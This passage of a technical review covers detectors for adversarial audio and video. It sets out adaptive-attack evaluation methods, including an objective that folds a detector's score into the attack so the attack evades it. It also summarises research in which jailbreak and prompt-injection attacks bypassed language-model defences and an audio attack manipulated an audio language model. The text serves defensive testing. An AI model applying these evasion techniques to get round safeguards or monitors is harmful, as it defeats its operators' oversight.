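| DistriBlock, bell curve | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| DistriBlock, network | 0.989 | 0.952 |

Noise flooding did better on noisy speech, perhaps because a little more noise changes an already noisy recording less. The other drops in AUC look small, but AUC doesn't measure how a detector performs at one fixed threshold. If an operator sets the threshold in a quiet room and then uses the detector in a noisy one, false alarms may rise more than you would expect from these figures.

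Cut-off words matter most in short recordings. If the temporal-dependency test has a threshold of 20%, one cut-off word doesn't raise an alarm in a 12-word part (8%), but it does in a three-word part (33%), such as half of a short spoken command.

If a tester plays only the adversarial recordings through a loudspeaker, a detector may appear to work because it recognises the effects of playback. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021) avoids this by playing and re-recording the ordinary clips in the same way.

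In video, a scene cut breaks the assumption that neighbouring frames show the same scene. In a film with a cut every five seconds and 24 frames per second, one frame in 120, or 0.8%, follows a frame from a different scene. If the detector compares each frame with the five before it, as AdvIT can, a cut affects five frames in 120, or 4%. Comparing with five frames instead of one catches more attacks but exposes more ordinary frames to false alarms. The detector could skip comparisons across cuts, but an attacker could then put altered frames right after a cut.

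Cuts also leave strong traces in PAT's transition frames. If A is the frame before the cut and B the frame after it, these two frames leave (B − A)/2 and (A − B)/2 instead of a nearly empty background. PAT flags a clip when it finds three suspicious frames, so two cuts could trigger a false alarm if its network misclassifies these traces as a perturbation. A shaking camera has a similar effect in every frame because the background no longer cancels. Optical flow can correct for some of the movement, but not for blur or for parts of the scene that were outside the earlier frame.

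In pose-estimation tests by Xiao and colleagues, the typical error of the predicted frame on ordinary video rose from 0.098 to 0.127 when they predicted it from five earlier frames instead of one. The spread of the errors nearly quadrupled, from 0.010 to 0.039, so some predictions were much worse than others. The AUC stayed close to 1, but it doesn't measure how often cuts or camera shake would cause false alarms. Jia's team used a rule that counts odd labels, and it appears to have flagged about 41% of clean clips.

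### Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors for images. Five gave no extra protection against attacks designed to evade them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. Some had looked much better when tested on weak attacks. One detector caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of stronger ones, though neither kind was designed to evade it, and it wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

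Their method, together with later work by Tramèr and colleagues, suggests the following procedure:

1. Fix the whole detector, including its threshold, and give the attacker full knowledge of it.
2. Put the detector's score into the attack's objective.
3. Where a step has no useful gradient, calculate one from a smooth approximation, as in the adaptive attacks on WaveGuard.
4. If the detector makes random choices, average the gradient over many of them at every step.
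5. Increase the number of steps and restarts until the attack stops improving, and try a different kind of attack.
6. Report the share of attacks that the detector catches at a fixed false positive rate.

With s for the detector's score and τ for its threshold, the second step can use

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·[ L(f(x + δ), t) + max( s(x + δ) − τ, 0 ) ]

If the threshold is 0.5 and an altered recording scores 0.8, the penalty is 0.3. Once the score falls to 0.5, the penalty is zero, and the attacker can focus on shrinking the perturbation. Against one of the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner first fooled the model, then started from that result to evade the detector.

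A badly chosen attack objective can make a weak detector look strong. One of the ten detectors, which measured uncertainty with dropout, caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced the failure to a term in the objective whose size varied too much for the optimiser. They then chose several random versions of the network, held them fixed, and minimised the average loss over all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

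Tramèr and colleagues list warning signs of such failures. An attack that knows about the defence should almost always do better than one that ignores it, so similar results suggest that something is wrong. More computation can also change the result. A group of image classifiers had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Larger steps reduced it to 26%, using 250 steps instead of ten reduced it to 10%, and three restarts reduced it to 7%. Adding a different kind of attack and repeating it reduced the accuracy to zero.

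A tester who runs several attacks should score the detector against the best attack for each input, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. Suppose one attack evades the detector on clips 1 to 5 out of ten, and another on clips 4 to 8. Each succeeds on half the clips, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on eight. If the designers then change the detector, they need to test it with a new adaptive attack.

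Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. This is a useful common standard, but operators also need the detection rate at much lower false positive rates. If one recording in 10,000 is adversarial, a million recordings include 100 adversarial ones, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises 9,999 false alarms.

A test without an adaptive attack can still serve as a basic check, although *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls such tests "of very limited utility". For example, *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tested noise reduction against an attack that wasn't designed to withstand it. The attack made an audio language model produce the phrase "Hey Qwen". Noise reduction lowered the attack's success rate to zero for audio that had been played and re-recorded, but only to 70% for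 the original file. The paper warns that an attacker who knew about the noise reduction could adapt.

### What guidance from 2025 and 2026 adds

Most of the recent guidance concerns language models. Defences for these models try to stop jailbreaks, which get a model to do something its developer forbids, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model processes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that bypassed 12 of these defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Four of the defences were detectors, and the most resistant detector still let 71% of attacks through.

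The paper recommends giving attackers a large computing budget, not relying on a small fixed set of known attacks, and including human testers. On some tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. Human testers are probably less useful for attacks that add faint noise to a waveform, since Nasr and colleagues note that simple algorithms broke image defences far more effectively than people could. They could help more with attacks that give spoken instructions to an audio language model.

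A defence that survives even a thorough test may not be secure. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats tests with non-adaptive attacks as a baseline that can overstate security.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) extends the protocol beyond missed attacks. Testers should also report how much useful work the system still does, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much computation the defence takes. For a speech detector, this could mean reporting the share of ordinary requests it interrupts and the delay it adds.

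*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences against an attacker who knows their inputs and decision rules but has no access to their parameters or gradients. Someone who has read the paper on a speech detector but can't obtain the operator's copy would be in this position. Testing against such an attacker is a useful addition to testing against one with full access, but can't replace it, because the detector's parameters may leak or an attacker may train a close copy.

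Adaptive attacks may also become easier. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate them. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly answers this with a tool that combines known attack techniques to suit each defence. On ten of 24 defended models, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than a standard set of attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI systems can break such defences on their own. If they become good at it, operators will be less able to rely on attackers lacking the skill.

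### Attacks outside research

Researchers made all the speech and video attacks described here, and none is a documented case of malicious use. Some of the attacks worked on commercial products, but these were demonstrations. "In the Real World" in the title of the 2025 audio paper refers to playing sounds aloud, not to a malicious attack.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews alleged real-world attacks on many kinds of machine learning, mostly from the MITRE ATLAS collection. In some cases, academics attacked real products without malice, and the paper questions who would want to carry out the same attack in practice.

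Evidence from network security supports this. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also states that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade intrusion detection. It describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as more practical.

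These findings don't rule out attacks on speech or video. Intruders on a network face different constraints from someone who uploads a song, and attacks such as Kenansville need no gradients. A successful attack could also be hard to recognise, because a wrong transcript looks much like an ordinary mistake. If an operator keeps only the transcript, nobody can later check the audio for signs of an attack.
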